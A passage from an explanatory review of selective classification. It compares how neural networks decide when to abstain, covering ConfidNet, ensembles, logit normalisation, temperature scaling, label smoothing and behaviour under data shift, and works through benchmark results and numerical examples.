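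The true class of a new input is unknown, so a second network, ConfidNet, estimates the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. It passes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer through five further layers to produce a score between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and the true-class probability on the training examples, while the classifier stays fixed. Finally, training also adjusts a separate copy of the classifier's feature layers to help ConfidNet estimate this probability.

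The clean separation between right and wrong answers depends on knowing the label, and ConfidNet loses part of that separation because it must estimate the true-class probability without the label. Its best estimate under squared error is the average true-class probability for inputs of that kind. If the softmax values equal the real class probabilities, this average is the sum of their squares. An input with probabilities of 0.58, 0.42 and 0 scores 0.51, and one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.44. ConfidNet would then give the first input a higher confidence score, although the second has the lower chance of error. Like Deep Gamblers, it departs from Chow's rule even in the ideal case, so any benefit must come from correcting the mistakes of real softmax outputs.

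ConfidNet's benefit was consistent but small. The comparison was cleaner than the one in the table above because all the scores were tested on the same classifier. ConfidNet raised the error AUROC from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10, from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.932 to 0.934 on SVHN. Monte Carlo dropout also reached 0.921 on CIFAR-10. ConfidNet made a larger improvement in the area under the precision–recall curve for errors, which focuses on how well the lowest scores pick out errors. This rose from 0.454 to 0.499 on CIFAR-10.

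A shortage of mistakes to learn from limits this approach, as it does other learned rejectors. Held-out data should in principle supply more of them, but a small held-out set also contains few errors if the network is accurate. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the data, the precision–recall score fell on five of six tasks, and on one set of handwritten digits it fell from 0.573 to 0.334. The score rose only slightly on the sixth task, CIFAR-100, even though the classifier was right on 96% of the training images and only 66% of the held-out ones. On CIFAR-10, predicting a probability worked better than predicting "right" or "wrong" (0.499 against 0.480), probably because every example then provides some information, not just the misclassified ones.

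### Disagreement between networks and checkpoints

Deep ensembles estimate uncertainty by combining several ordinary networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes the usual procedure of averaging the networks' softmax outputs and using the largest average as the confidence score. Suppose one network gives 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", while another gives the reverse. Each network alone has a confidence score of 0.9, but the average is 0.5 for both classes, so the ensemble abstains. If both give "cat" 0.9, the average stays at 0.9. Averaging also tends to improve classification, because the networks make partly different mistakes.

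An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Training-dynamics methods measure similar disagreement within a single training run. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022) builds on the idea that a network tends to be right on inputs that behave like examples it has successfully learned. The engineer saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint predicts a label for a new input, and the score measures how much these labels disagree with the final network's label. Disagreement late in training suggests that the final label may be wrong.

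For example, the final network may label two pictures "truck" with a confidence of 0.99. If the checkpoints consistently predicted "truck" from early on for the first picture but kept switching between "truck" and "car" for the second, the method rejects the second picture first. It works with any network whose checkpoints still exist because it needs no new loss, but it requires storing the checkpoints and running every one on each new input.

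### Discarding the part that learned to abstain

In 2023, Leo Feng and co-authors trained networks with methods such as SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training, then ignored the selection head or abstention output and used a threshold on the largest class probability to decide when to abstain. This worked better than the purpose-built outputs at every coverage and on every dataset they tested, and it required no extra computation.

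The earlier papers contained hints of this. SelectiveNet's gains hardly depended on the coverage it was trained for, and Liu and colleagues had credited their results to the network's internal representation. A likely explanation is that the special losses act as regularisation, which improves the class probabilities by keeping the network from fitting its hardest examples too closely. The selection output has less to learn from, because the network makes few errors on its training data by the end of training.

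Feng's group also suspected that an extra class makes the network overfit to easy examples. They therefore added a term to the loss that penalises the entropy of the outputs, which favours decisive predictions. Combined with the softmax threshold, this term gave the best results published at the time. Their work weakened the case for the learned selection rule but not for the special training.

The broadest independent test also casts doubt on the training. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tables. Earlier comparisons had covered at most seven methods and ten datasets. Pugnana and colleagues used the same network design for all methods on a given dataset and set every threshold on held-out data, for seven coverages from 70% to 99%.

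To average over datasets of different difficulty, they divided each method's selective risk by that of always naming the most common class, so lower values are better. On datasets with more than two classes, an ensemble with a softmax threshold did best, scoring 0.182 at 99% coverage and 0.117 at 70%. A single ordinary network with a softmax threshold came second, at 0.197 and 0.127. On two-class datasets, the two were nearly tied at 70% coverage, with the ensemble at 0.365 and the single network at 0.363. Deep Gamblers had the worst average on two-class data, at 0.564. With two classes, its payoff must lie between 1 and 2, a range in which training may collapse easily. Liu and colleagues needed the cross-entropy warm-up for every payoff they tried on their cats-and-dogs dataset.

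Two methods that Franc and colleagues proposed did worst on data with more classes. Both train a separate model to predict the classifier's errors and reserve half the training data for it, so the classifier learns from only half as many examples. This probably explains part of their poor performance.

When Pugnana and colleagues ranked the methods, the ensemble with a softmax threshold came first at every coverage, but at least nine other methods were always statistically indistinguishable from it. SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and ConfidNet each did significantly worse than the leaders at least once. Self-adaptive training, with or without its abstention output, never did, and neither did the single network with a softmax threshold.

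The benchmark mostly supports Feng's finding. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the leaders in some comparisons when it used its selection head, but not when it used the softmax threshold. The exception was the version with the added entropy term, which fell behind even with the softmax threshold. Similarly, among ensembles, a score based on the entropy of the outputs was significantly worse than the leaders in at least one comparison, but the softmax score was not.

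The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the methods are equally good. Pugnana and colleagues trained on a single split of each dataset and resampled only the test data, so their results don't show how much a method varies between training runs. They also tried only 20 combinations of settings per method, which disadvantages methods with many settings. At least one trained method, Deep Gamblers, did well under AUGRC in Traub's comparison on CIFAR-10. The benchmark also predates newer trained methods, such as the one in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026), which discusses SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers as earlier methods of this kind.

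### The price of retraining

The evidence suggests that special training can produce a somewhat better classifier, but that the part of the network that learns to abstain adds little or nothing. Self-adaptive training is the strongest example. It had the best original results at 90% and 95% coverage on CIFAR-10 and still performed well in the benchmark. But no trained method has reliably outperformed an ensemble of ordinary networks, and across many datasets a single ordinary network performs nearly as well.

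The methods differ more in how much computation they need than in their error rates. SelectiveNet needs a new network for each coverage, so the benchmark's seven coverages required seven training runs per dataset, in addition to a search for good settings that took more than 15 days on some large datasets. Deep Gamblers can use one network for every coverage, but finding the payoff takes a lot of computation, since the original search on CIFAR-10 covered 40 values between 2 and 9.8. Self-adaptive training needs about as much computation as ordinary training, and ConfidNet adds a second, smaller network to an unchanged classifier.

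A hospital that has bought a finished classifier usually can't use SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers or self-adaptive training, because all three require retraining the classifier on the original data. It can set a threshold on softmax confidence in an afternoon, or use another score computed from the same outputs, as in the post-hoc methods that Cattelan and Silva compare. If it can retrain, ten ordinary networks are the safer choice on current evidence, provided it can also run all ten on every scan.

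## Why can an accurate, well-calibrated network be poor at abstaining?

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy averaged over many inputs, but abstaining well requires confidence to be lower on the inputs the network is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a tumour classifier is right on 95% of scans and gives every scan a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold accepts either all the scans or none of them, so the classifier cannot reject its likely errors without rejecting every other scan too.

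Suppose that half of the scans are easy, and that the classifier is right on 99% of them and 91% of the rest. A second classifier makes the same predictions but gives the easy scans a confidence of 0.99 and the hard ones 0.91. It is also perfectly calibrated, and at 50% coverage it errs on 1% of the accepted scans instead of 5%. With a rejection cost of d = 0.08, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 0.92, so the second classifier rejects the hard scans. Its average cost is 0.045, compared with 0.050 for the first, which answers everything.

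A classifier can also be inaccurate and badly calibrated but good at abstaining. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Ido Galil and co-authors describe a hypothetical stock market classifier that is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.4 on average. Yet rejecting every prediction with confidence below 0.5 removes all the errors and keeps the 40% of predictions that are right. Its error AUROC is 1, compared with 0.5 for a classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95.

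### Ranking in 523 image classifiers

Galil and co-authors found that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking in real networks, too. They tested 523 publicly available classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly using softmax confidence. The best ranking came from ViT-L/16-384, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), with an error AUROC of 0.885. The worst came from EfficientNet-V2-XL, at about 0.77.

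The two networks have similar accuracies, 87.1% and 85.6%, but differ greatly as selective classifiers. One vision transformer was right on 99% of the images it accepted at 47% coverage, while EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach 95% accuracy on accepted images at any coverage. A smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, was less accurate overall than EfficientNet-V2-XL but exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

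Across all the networks, better ranking was only loosely correlated with better calibration (a rank correlation of 0.44). Within a family of similar networks, the relationship could be strong in either direction. Networks that ranked better were usually better calibrated among 33 ResNets, a widely used older design (0.74), but worse calibrated among 28 XCiTs, a variant of the vision transformer (0.76). Neither accuracy nor size correlated much with calibration across the whole collection.

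To isolate the effect of training, Galil and co-authors compared pairs of networks that differed in only one way. Distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of another network (the teacher), improved both ranking and calibration the most, even when the teacher was much worse at both. Galil and co-authors could not explain why some vision transformers did so well. Other training recipes produced vision transformers without this advantage, and one group that did well was not pretrained on additional data, so neither the design nor the amount of data seems to be the reason.

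### Normalising the logits

Cattelan and Silva asked whether a better confidence score could repair networks like EfficientNet-V2-XL without retraining. They took 84 ImageNet classifiers, tuned more than 20 scores on 5,000 labelled images and tested them on another 45,000, repeating this for ten random splits. The best score doesn't use the softmax function at all. It subtracts the average logit m from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result:

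max_k (z_k − m) / (Σ |z_j − m|^p)^(1/p).

The exponent p is the only number to tune. A large p makes the denominator depend mostly on the largest logits. Cattelan and Silva tried whole numbers from 0 to 10 and kept the one with the lowest AURC on the tuning images, which was often 5 or 6. Fewer than 500 images, or fewer than one for every two classes, were enough for nearly the best result.

The table shows normalised AURC, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is no better than chance. The last column averages the reduction over all 84 networks. Increases, and reductions below 0.01, count as zero because an engineer can keep softmax confidence wherever another score doesn't help.

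| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average reduction, 84 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| Softmax, temperature tuned for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| Softmax, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Highest logit minus second highest | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| Highest logit, unnormalised | 0.768 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Highest logit, normalised | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

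Normalisation removed more than 60% of EfficientNet-V2-XL's excess AURC. The network could then reach a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage, whereas with softmax confidence its error rate had never fallen below 5%. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, got slightly worse. Of the 84 networks, 58 clearly improved. For the other 26, softmax confidence was already about as good as any score tested.

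When each network used its best confidence score, ranking the networks by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Part of this agreement arises because AURC depends on accuracy, but Cattelan and Silva found the same pattern in the coverage each network could reach at a fixed accuracy. A comparison that thresholds only raw softmax confidence can therefore make an ordinary network look much worse at abstaining than it would be with a better score.

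Two hypothetical images show how normalisation can help. On image A, the predicted class leads each of the other 999 classes by 7. On image B, it leads the runner-up by only 0.5 and each of the rest by 12.

| Score | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Softmax confidence with all logits doubled | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| Normalised highest logit, p = 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

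For image A, no other class comes close to the top one. Its softmax confidence is low only because 999 probabilities of about 0.0005 add up to 0.48. If these probabilities were accurate, the classifier would be right to accept B first. But if the network consistently gives too much probability to implausible classes, A is the safer prediction. Normalisation separates the two images because most centred logits are close to zero and become negligible when raised to the fifth power.

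This kind of underconfidence occurs in EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of EfficientNet-V2-XL. The classes it ranked 100th or lower together had twice the weight of the runner-up in the softmax calculation. After normalisation, they had 2% of the runner-up's weight. Cattelan and Silva had expected to correct overconfidence, which training can cause by making the logits ever larger. Their results suggested underconfidence instead, because networks with many confidences near 1 usually had a good ranking already, and those with more moderate confidences gained most.

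### When temperature changes the order

Doubling the logits in the example is a case of temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all logits by a number T before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme and one above 1 makes them more even, but the predicted class stays the same. If g_j is the amount by which class j trails the predicted class, the softmax confidence becomes

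1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_j/T)).

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits and rises with it at every temperature, so changing the temperature cannot reorder the inputs. With three or more classes, the order can change, because a low temperature gives more weight to the second-highest logit and a high temperature gives more weight to the number of competing classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher.

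Two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures, but this doesn't support their argument that temperature scaling can reorder only a vanishingly small share of inputs. Two inputs are tied only at the crossing but stay in the new order beyond it, so moving from T = 1 to T = 0.5 reverses every pair whose curves cross once between those values. In Cattelan and Silva's tests, tuning the temperature for AURC raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's error AUROC from 0.773 to 0.861. This means that at least 8.7% of the pairs of one right and one wrong prediction changed order, or about 22 million pairs in the test set.

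The effect depends on what the temperature is tuned for. The usual method maximises the likelihood, which is the probability that the network gives to the true labels of held-out images. This rewards accurate probabilities, regardless of how they rank the inputs. In the 84-network study, it reduced the average calibration error from 0.131 to 0.030. Tuning for AURC only reduced the error to 0.104, so a temperature that ranks predictions well can leave the network badly calibrated. But for EfficientNet-V2-XL, tuning for likelihood improved the ranking measure only from 0.440 to 0.351, about a third of the improvement from tuning for AURC, which brought it to 0.196. The best-calibrated version of a network can therefore still rank its predictions poorly.

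The effect of temperature scaling on ranking also depends on the network. When Galil and co-authors tuned the temperature for likelihood, ranking improved for most networks. Those that improved usually had a temperature below 1, which corrects underconfidence, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Rabanser and Papernot applied the same method to three networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, and calibration improved but the ranking hardly changed. Networks trained this way are often overconfident, so there was probably little underconfidence to correct. Their result is compatible with the large gains on ImageNet and doesn't show that temperature scaling is generally too weak to improve abstention.

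Some other calibration methods cannot improve the ranking. Applying a strictly increasing function to the confidences leaves their order unchanged. Histogram binning makes the ranking worse because it replaces all the confidences in a bin with a single value, so the order within each bin becomes arbitrary.

### Label smoothing as a cause

Cattelan and Silva suspected two training techniques that replace definite labels with softer ones. Label smoothing takes a share α of the target from the true class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. Both are common in modern training because they can improve accuracy.

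The evidence against label smoothing is strong. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch and varied only α, using two network designs on ImageNet and a third on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset in which the network classifies every pixel. Label smoothing made selective classification worse in all three cases, and larger values of α made it worse still. The smoothed networks were slightly better at high coverage but fell behind as coverage decreased. On ImageNet, none of the smoothed networks could answer more than a tiny share of images at an error rate of 1%.

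In another test, Xia and colleagues mixed photographs with sketches and let each network accept the 10% of images it was most confident about. Among the accepted photographs, the error rate was 1.2% with ordinary training, 2.3% with label smoothing at α = 0.1 and 3.8% at α = 0.3. They also found that many of the networks with poor rankings in the two large ImageNet studies had used label smoothing. They note that papers often don't mention the technique because it is so common, and cite the EfficientNet-V2 paper as an example.

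In theory, label smoothing should be harmless. If p is the true probability of a class, a perfectly trained network would output (1 − α)p + α/K, which rises with p and so leaves the ranking unchanged. The damage must come from imperfect training. Xia and colleagues therefore compared the slopes of the two losses with respect to the logits, which determine how each training step changes the network. Relative to ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing pushes down the logit of the predicted class with a strength of

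α × (probability that the prediction is right − 1/K).

Suppose a network has the same confidence in two predictions, but one has a 95% chance of being right and the other only 40%. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the downward push from label smoothing is 0.095 on the better prediction and 0.040 on the worse one. It therefore lowers the network's confidence most where high confidence is justified.

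This calculation describes single training steps, so it cannot by itself establish how the finished network behaves, but results on the test images supported it. Among predictions with the same softmax confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50 had higher top logits on its errors than on its correct answers. With ordinary training, top logits hardly differed between errors and correct answers.

The same pattern helps explain why normalising the logits works. Suppose the two highest logits are 12 and 10 for one image and 20 and 18 for another, and all the others are near zero. The softmax confidence is 0.88 for both images, because it depends on the differences between logits. The normalised score at p = 5 depends on their ratio and is 0.93 for the first image and 0.91 for the second. Normalising therefore ranks the image with the higher logits lower, which helps if high logits are a sign of error.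 Xia and colleagues prove a version of this in which all the logits rise by the same amount. Their proof does not cover Cattelan and Silva's method, which subtracts the average logit and so cancels such a rise, but the effect remains when only the leading logits are higher, as in the example.

In the experiments, normalisation largely restored the ability to abstain well in networks trained with label smoothing and made little difference to the others. An engineer can keep the accuracy gained from label smoothing and still have a useful reject option, as long as the confidence score is not the raw softmax value.

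The evidence against mixup is weaker. Cattelan and Silva cite experiments by Fei Zhu and co-authors in which mixup made errors harder to detect, as do Xia and colleagues, but neither group tested mixup separately. Distillation also uses soft labels and gave the best results in Galil's comparison, so soft labels are not always harmful. The difference may be that a teacher gives softer labels to ambiguous images, while label smoothing treats every image alike.

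### Dividing up the gap to a perfect ordering

Poor ranking is only one reason why a selective classifier falls short of a perfect ordering. Rabanser and Papernot tried to separate the causes. They start from the gap, at a given coverage, between the accuracy limit set by a perfect ordering and the selective accuracy the classifier achieves. For two classes, let η be the probability that the true label is 1, and let q be the probability that the classifier's prediction is right. Their bound on the gap is the sum of five terms:

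- **Label noise:** the average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over the accepted inputs. This is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on them.
- **Model limits:** the average of |q − η| over the accepted inputs, intended to measure how far the classifier is from the best possible one.
- **Ranking error:** the average q of the inputs that the best ordering would accept, minus the average q of those actually accepted.
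- **Sampling noise:** a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of test inputs.
- **Other slack:** imperfect optimisation, distribution shift, and smaller effects such as tied scores.

The second term contains a mistake. If the classifier predicts 1, then q = η, so the term is zero whether the prediction is good or bad. If it predicts 0, then q = 1 − η, and the term can be large even when 0 is the best possible prediction.

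The bound can fail as a result. For example, suppose all inputs have the same η, the classifier always gives the same answer, and it accepts 10% of the inputs. A perfect ordering would allow an accuracy of 1 at this coverage. There is no ranking error, because the classifier is equally likely to be right on every input. The table covers four versions of this example, ignoring sampling noise and other slack.

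| η | Prediction | q | Actual gap | Label noise | Model limits, as printed | Printed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the gap is four times the supposed upper bound. The second row is the same case with the class names swapped, and the bound holds. In the last row, the classifier makes the best possible prediction, but the printed term still attributes 0.6 to the model.

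Neither proof in the paper avoids the problem. The short proof in the main text presents the gap as an exact sum in which the model's contribution is the average of q minus the share of correct predictions. These two are equal by definition, so the contribution is always zero. The sum would then be 0.2 in the first row, where the gap is 0.8.

The longer proof in the appendix correctly splits the gap into the ranking error and a remainder, but then replaces the remainder with the same quantity that is always zero. It then bounds the distance between η and the outcome (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong) by the label noise. This bound fails in the first row, where a correct prediction gives a distance of 0.8 and the label noise is 0.2.

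Replacing |q − η| with max(η, 1 − η) − q makes the bound valid and gives the exact gap in all four rows. But the first two terms then add to the average of 1 − q, which is the error rate among the accepted inputs. The gap can never exceed that error rate, because no accuracy exceeds 1. The repaired bound therefore holds even without the ranking term, and its terms cannot be used to measure how much each cause contributes.

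The first line of the appendix proof gives a more useful division:

gap = (accuracy limit − average q under the best ordering) + ranking error.

Without label noise, each prediction is certainly right or certainly wrong, so the best ordering reaches the limit and the part in brackets is zero. Ranking error then accounts for the entire gap, however weak the model is, because the limit already reflects the classifier's overall accuracy. With label noise, some of the gap remains under any ordering.

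The experiments are informative even though the theorem is wrong as printed. On artificial data, adding label noise lowered selective accuracy. The gap was larger for CIFAR images whose labels human annotators disagreed about. Larger networks had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this to model limits, but they summarise the gap with E-AURC, which tends to fall as accuracy rises even if the ranking is no better.

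Rabanser and Papernot's comparison of confidence scores on CIFAR-100, which bears more directly on ranking, found that ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, self-adaptive training reduced it slightly, and temperature scaling left it almost unchanged. They also propose testing for ranking error by training a second model to predict the network's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the network's own confidence does, the confidence score is missing information that could improve the ranking.

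## Does confidence still pick out the errors when the data shift?

When the data shift, a classifier can make more errors, and its confidence can become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its confidence can also stay high while its accuracy falls, so a threshold chosen on the old data lets the additional errors through.

Suppose engineers at one hospital set a confidence threshold of 0.8 for a tumour classifier. There, 80% of scans are easy, and the classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on these and labels 95% of them correctly. The rest are hard, and it has a confidence of 0.6 on these and labels 60% of them correctly. At a second hospital, only half of the scans are easy. The table compares three ways the confidence scores might behave there.

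| Hospital | Accuracy | Error AUROC | Coverage | Errors among accepted scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 0.77 | 80% | 5% |
| Second, confidence still accurate | 77.5% | 0.75 | 50% | 5% |
| Second, confidence unrelated to difficulty | 77.5% | 0.50 | 50% | 22.5% |
| Second, right order but confidence always above 0.8 | 77.5% | 0.75 | 100% | 22.5% |

If confidence stays accurate when the data shift, the classifier abstains more often and the error rate on accepted scans stays at 5%. If confidence no longer reflects difficulty, the classifier rejects just as many scans but the wrong ones, and no other threshold would help. If confidence still ranks the scans correctly but is too high, a higher threshold would restore the 5% error rate, but someone first has to notice that the old one no longer works.

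Whether a classifier should abstain also depends on the kind of shift. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, separate shifts that leave the correct label unchanged from shifts that bring in new classes. Their example is a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. A blurred ape, or an ape of an unfamiliar breed, is still an ape, so the classifier should answer if it gets the label right. A meerkat is neither, so any answer is an error. They criticise much of the research on detecting unfamiliar inputs for rewarding methods that flag the unfamiliar ape even when the classifier labels it correctly.

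### Corrupted photographs

Cattelan and Silva tested their ImageNet classifiers on two kinds of shifted images. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-C contains the original test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. Cattelan and Silva tuned the confidence scores on clean images only, since an engineer would not normally have examples of a future shift.

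The table shows what share of the shifted images a ResNet-50 could answer while keeping its clean-image accuracy of 80.8%. It gives this share, called the coverage, for three confidence scores, one of them the normalised logits. The last column gives the highest coverage possible, which a score would reach if it ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. This maximum is the accuracy on the shifted images divided by 80.8%.

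| Images | Accuracy (%) | Softmax confidence | Softmax, temperature tuned for AURC | Normalised logits | Perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 55.9 | 58.6 | 72.9 |

Confidence remained useful. Of every 100 images at corruption level 2, the network got 59 right and 41 wrong. To regain its old accuracy, it had to reject 31 errors and 17 correct answers using softmax confidence, or 30 errors and only 12 correct answers using normalised logits. Even at level 4, where accuracy was 37.9%, the network regained its old accuracy at about 25% coverage using softmax confidence with a tuned temperature.

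These coverages depend on a threshold chosen using the correct labels of the shifted images. The network reaches 80.8% accuracy on clean images without abstaining, so a threshold carried over from them would also accept every corrupted image, with an error rate of 41% at level 2. The test therefore measures whether confidence ranks the answers well, not whether confidence falls far enough to trigger abstention.

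Every classifier ranked its predictions worse on ImageNetV2, as measured by a higher normalised AURC (NAURC). The new values were close to a linear function of those on the original images (correlation 0.983). Cattelan and Silva argue that the fall in accuracy explains this. Less accurate classifiers tend to rank their predictions worse even on clean images, and the shifted results follow the same trend. So do the results for six networks they tested on corrupted images, from the old AlexNet to the modern ConvNeXt-Large. On this view, shift worsens the ranking only as much as the lower accuracy would predict, and a good network on corrupted images ranks about as well as a weaker network on clean ones.

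The correlation is strong, but it cannot show that lower accuracy causes the worse ranking. Whatever the cause, users of a weaker network get both its lower accuracy and its worse ranking.

### How accuracy alone can widen the gap

Part of the trend probably arises because the measures depend on accuracy. Suppose a classifier has only two confidence levels and gives the higher one to 85% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong answers, whatever its accuracy. Its error AUROC would stay at 0.85. But if its accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, its NAURC would rise from 0.26 to 0.34, and its excess AURC (E-AURC) would more than triple, from 0.037 to 0.124. A reader who saw only these two measures would wrongly conclude that confidence had become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

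Tests by Rabanser and Papernot seem to contradict Cattelan and Silva's. One test used CIFAR-10 images with the same 15 kinds of corruption. Another used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for cancer detection whose test images come from a different hospital. In the third, they slanted, rotated or moved artificial test points in a plane. The gap to a perfect ordering widened in all three settings, and on the CIFAR-10 images it grew as the corruption became more severe. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and that selective classifiers become "over-confidently wrong".

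The average of this gap over all coverages is E-AURC, so lost accuracy alone can widen the gap considerably, as in the two-level example. The curves show that these classifiers fall further short of a perfect ordering under shift, and users experience that shortfall. But the ordering may be no worse than the fall in accuracy would predict, so the curves do not refute Cattelan and Silva's explanation. The gap also does not measure the level of confidence, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

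Rabanser and Papernot also include shift in their theory, through a term that measures the largest difference between the training and test data that any function in a given set can detect. They infer that larger shifts lead to wider gaps. But the term is only an upper limit, so a larger shift allows a wider gap without implying one. If the new hospital sent mostly easy scans, its data would differ from the training data, yet the gap could well shrink.

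Traub and colleagues' formula for AUGRC can settle such questions, because it gives the error AUROC once AUGRC and the accuracy on the shifted data are known. They tested classifiers on the same hospital data, and with softmax confidence AUGRC rose from 0.008 to 0.091 at the new hospital. Their table of results does not give the accuracies, however, so it is unclear how much of this rise comes from a worse ordering. An AUGRC of 0.091 could mean an error rate of 18% with random confidence, an error rate of 43% with a perfect ordering, or anything in between.

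### Satellite images under cloud

The most pessimistic results come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The last was a simple baseline with random filters. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of each, which is a common way to use such models.

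They used four datasets of labelled scenes with 10 to 45 classes and corrupted the test images in three ways, each at five levels. Simulated clouds and their shadows covered from about 20% of the image to all of it. Sensor noise became stronger with each level, and motion blur smeared the image across 3 to 21 pixels. They trained the classifiers only on clean images.

On clean images, the satellite encoders averaged 0.847 accuracy and the others 0.839. Both groups were well calibrated, with average calibration errors of 0.034 and 0.038. Average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at cloud level 3 and 0.15 at level 5. Sensor noise reduced accuracy more, to 0.08 at level 5, while motion blur reduced it only to 0.47.

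Confidence fell much less than accuracy. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the calibration error, so adding the two gives an upper limit on average confidence. This limit is 0.88 on clean images, 0.65 under the heaviest cloud, where accuracy was 0.15, and 0.75 under the strongest noise, where accuracy was 0.08. Almost every classifier was overconfident, so the true averages are probably close to these limits.

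Lehmann and colleagues then tested abstention by rejecting the least confident 10% of the images and measuring how much accuracy improved on the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe, and became slightly negative for three satellite encoders under sensor noise and for the random baseline under cloud. They also measured E-AURC, which rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. They conclude that abstention cannot avoid the errors, because the classifiers make them with high confidence.

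Both measures overstate the damage to the ordering. Rejecting 10% of the images can raise accuracy from a to at most a/0.9, which happens only if every rejected answer was wrong. At an accuracy of 15%, even a perfect ordering would gain only 1.7 percentage points, and the possible gain approaches zero as accuracy does. The table shows this limit and the E-AURC of the two-level classifier from the earlier example, whose error AUROC stays at 0.85.

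| Images | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from rejecting 10% (points) | E-AURC, reported | E-AURC, constant error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 9.3 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 0.47 | 5.2 | 0.148 | 0.109 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 3.8 | 0.187 | 0.124 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 0.201 | 0.121 |

More than half of the rise in E-AURC at cloud level 3 would have occurred with an unchanged error AUROC. The rest of the rise suggests that the ordering got worse. To match the reported values, the two-level classifier's error AUROC would have to fall from 0.85 to about 0.80 under blur, 0.77 at cloud level 3 and 0.70 at level 5. These estimates are rough because they treat averages over 16 encoders and four datasets as a single classifier, but they suggest that confidence orders the answers considerably better than chance, even under heavy cloud. The negative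 gains are stronger evidence of poor ordering, since they mean that the classifiers were right slightly more often on the rejected images than on the accepted ones.

E-AURC also behaves strangely at low accuracy. A random confidence score has an E-AURC of −a·log a, where a is the accuracy. This is largest at an accuracy of 37% and falls as accuracy drops further. Lehmann and colleagues found that E-AURC fell again under strong noise, and correctly attributed this to the collapse in accuracy rather than a recovery in the quality of the confidence scores. The same effect may explain why the link they found between more accurate encoders and better E-AURC on clean images disappeared or reversed under heavy cloud and noise.

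In their introduction, Lehmann and colleagues write that under the heaviest cloud "coverage is near total" and accuracy falls to 0.15. "Coverage" could mean the share of images the classifiers accepted, as it usually does in selective classification, or the share of each image hidden by the simulated clouds, which is also nearly total at that level. On the first reading, the classifiers accepted nearly every image and got 85% of them wrong. That would require a fairly low confidence threshold, and the paper gives none for this statement. Because average confidence is at most 0.65, a threshold of 0.9 would accept no more than 72% of the images, though accepting that many at 15% accuracy would still be disastrous.

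### Why satellite encoders stayed confident

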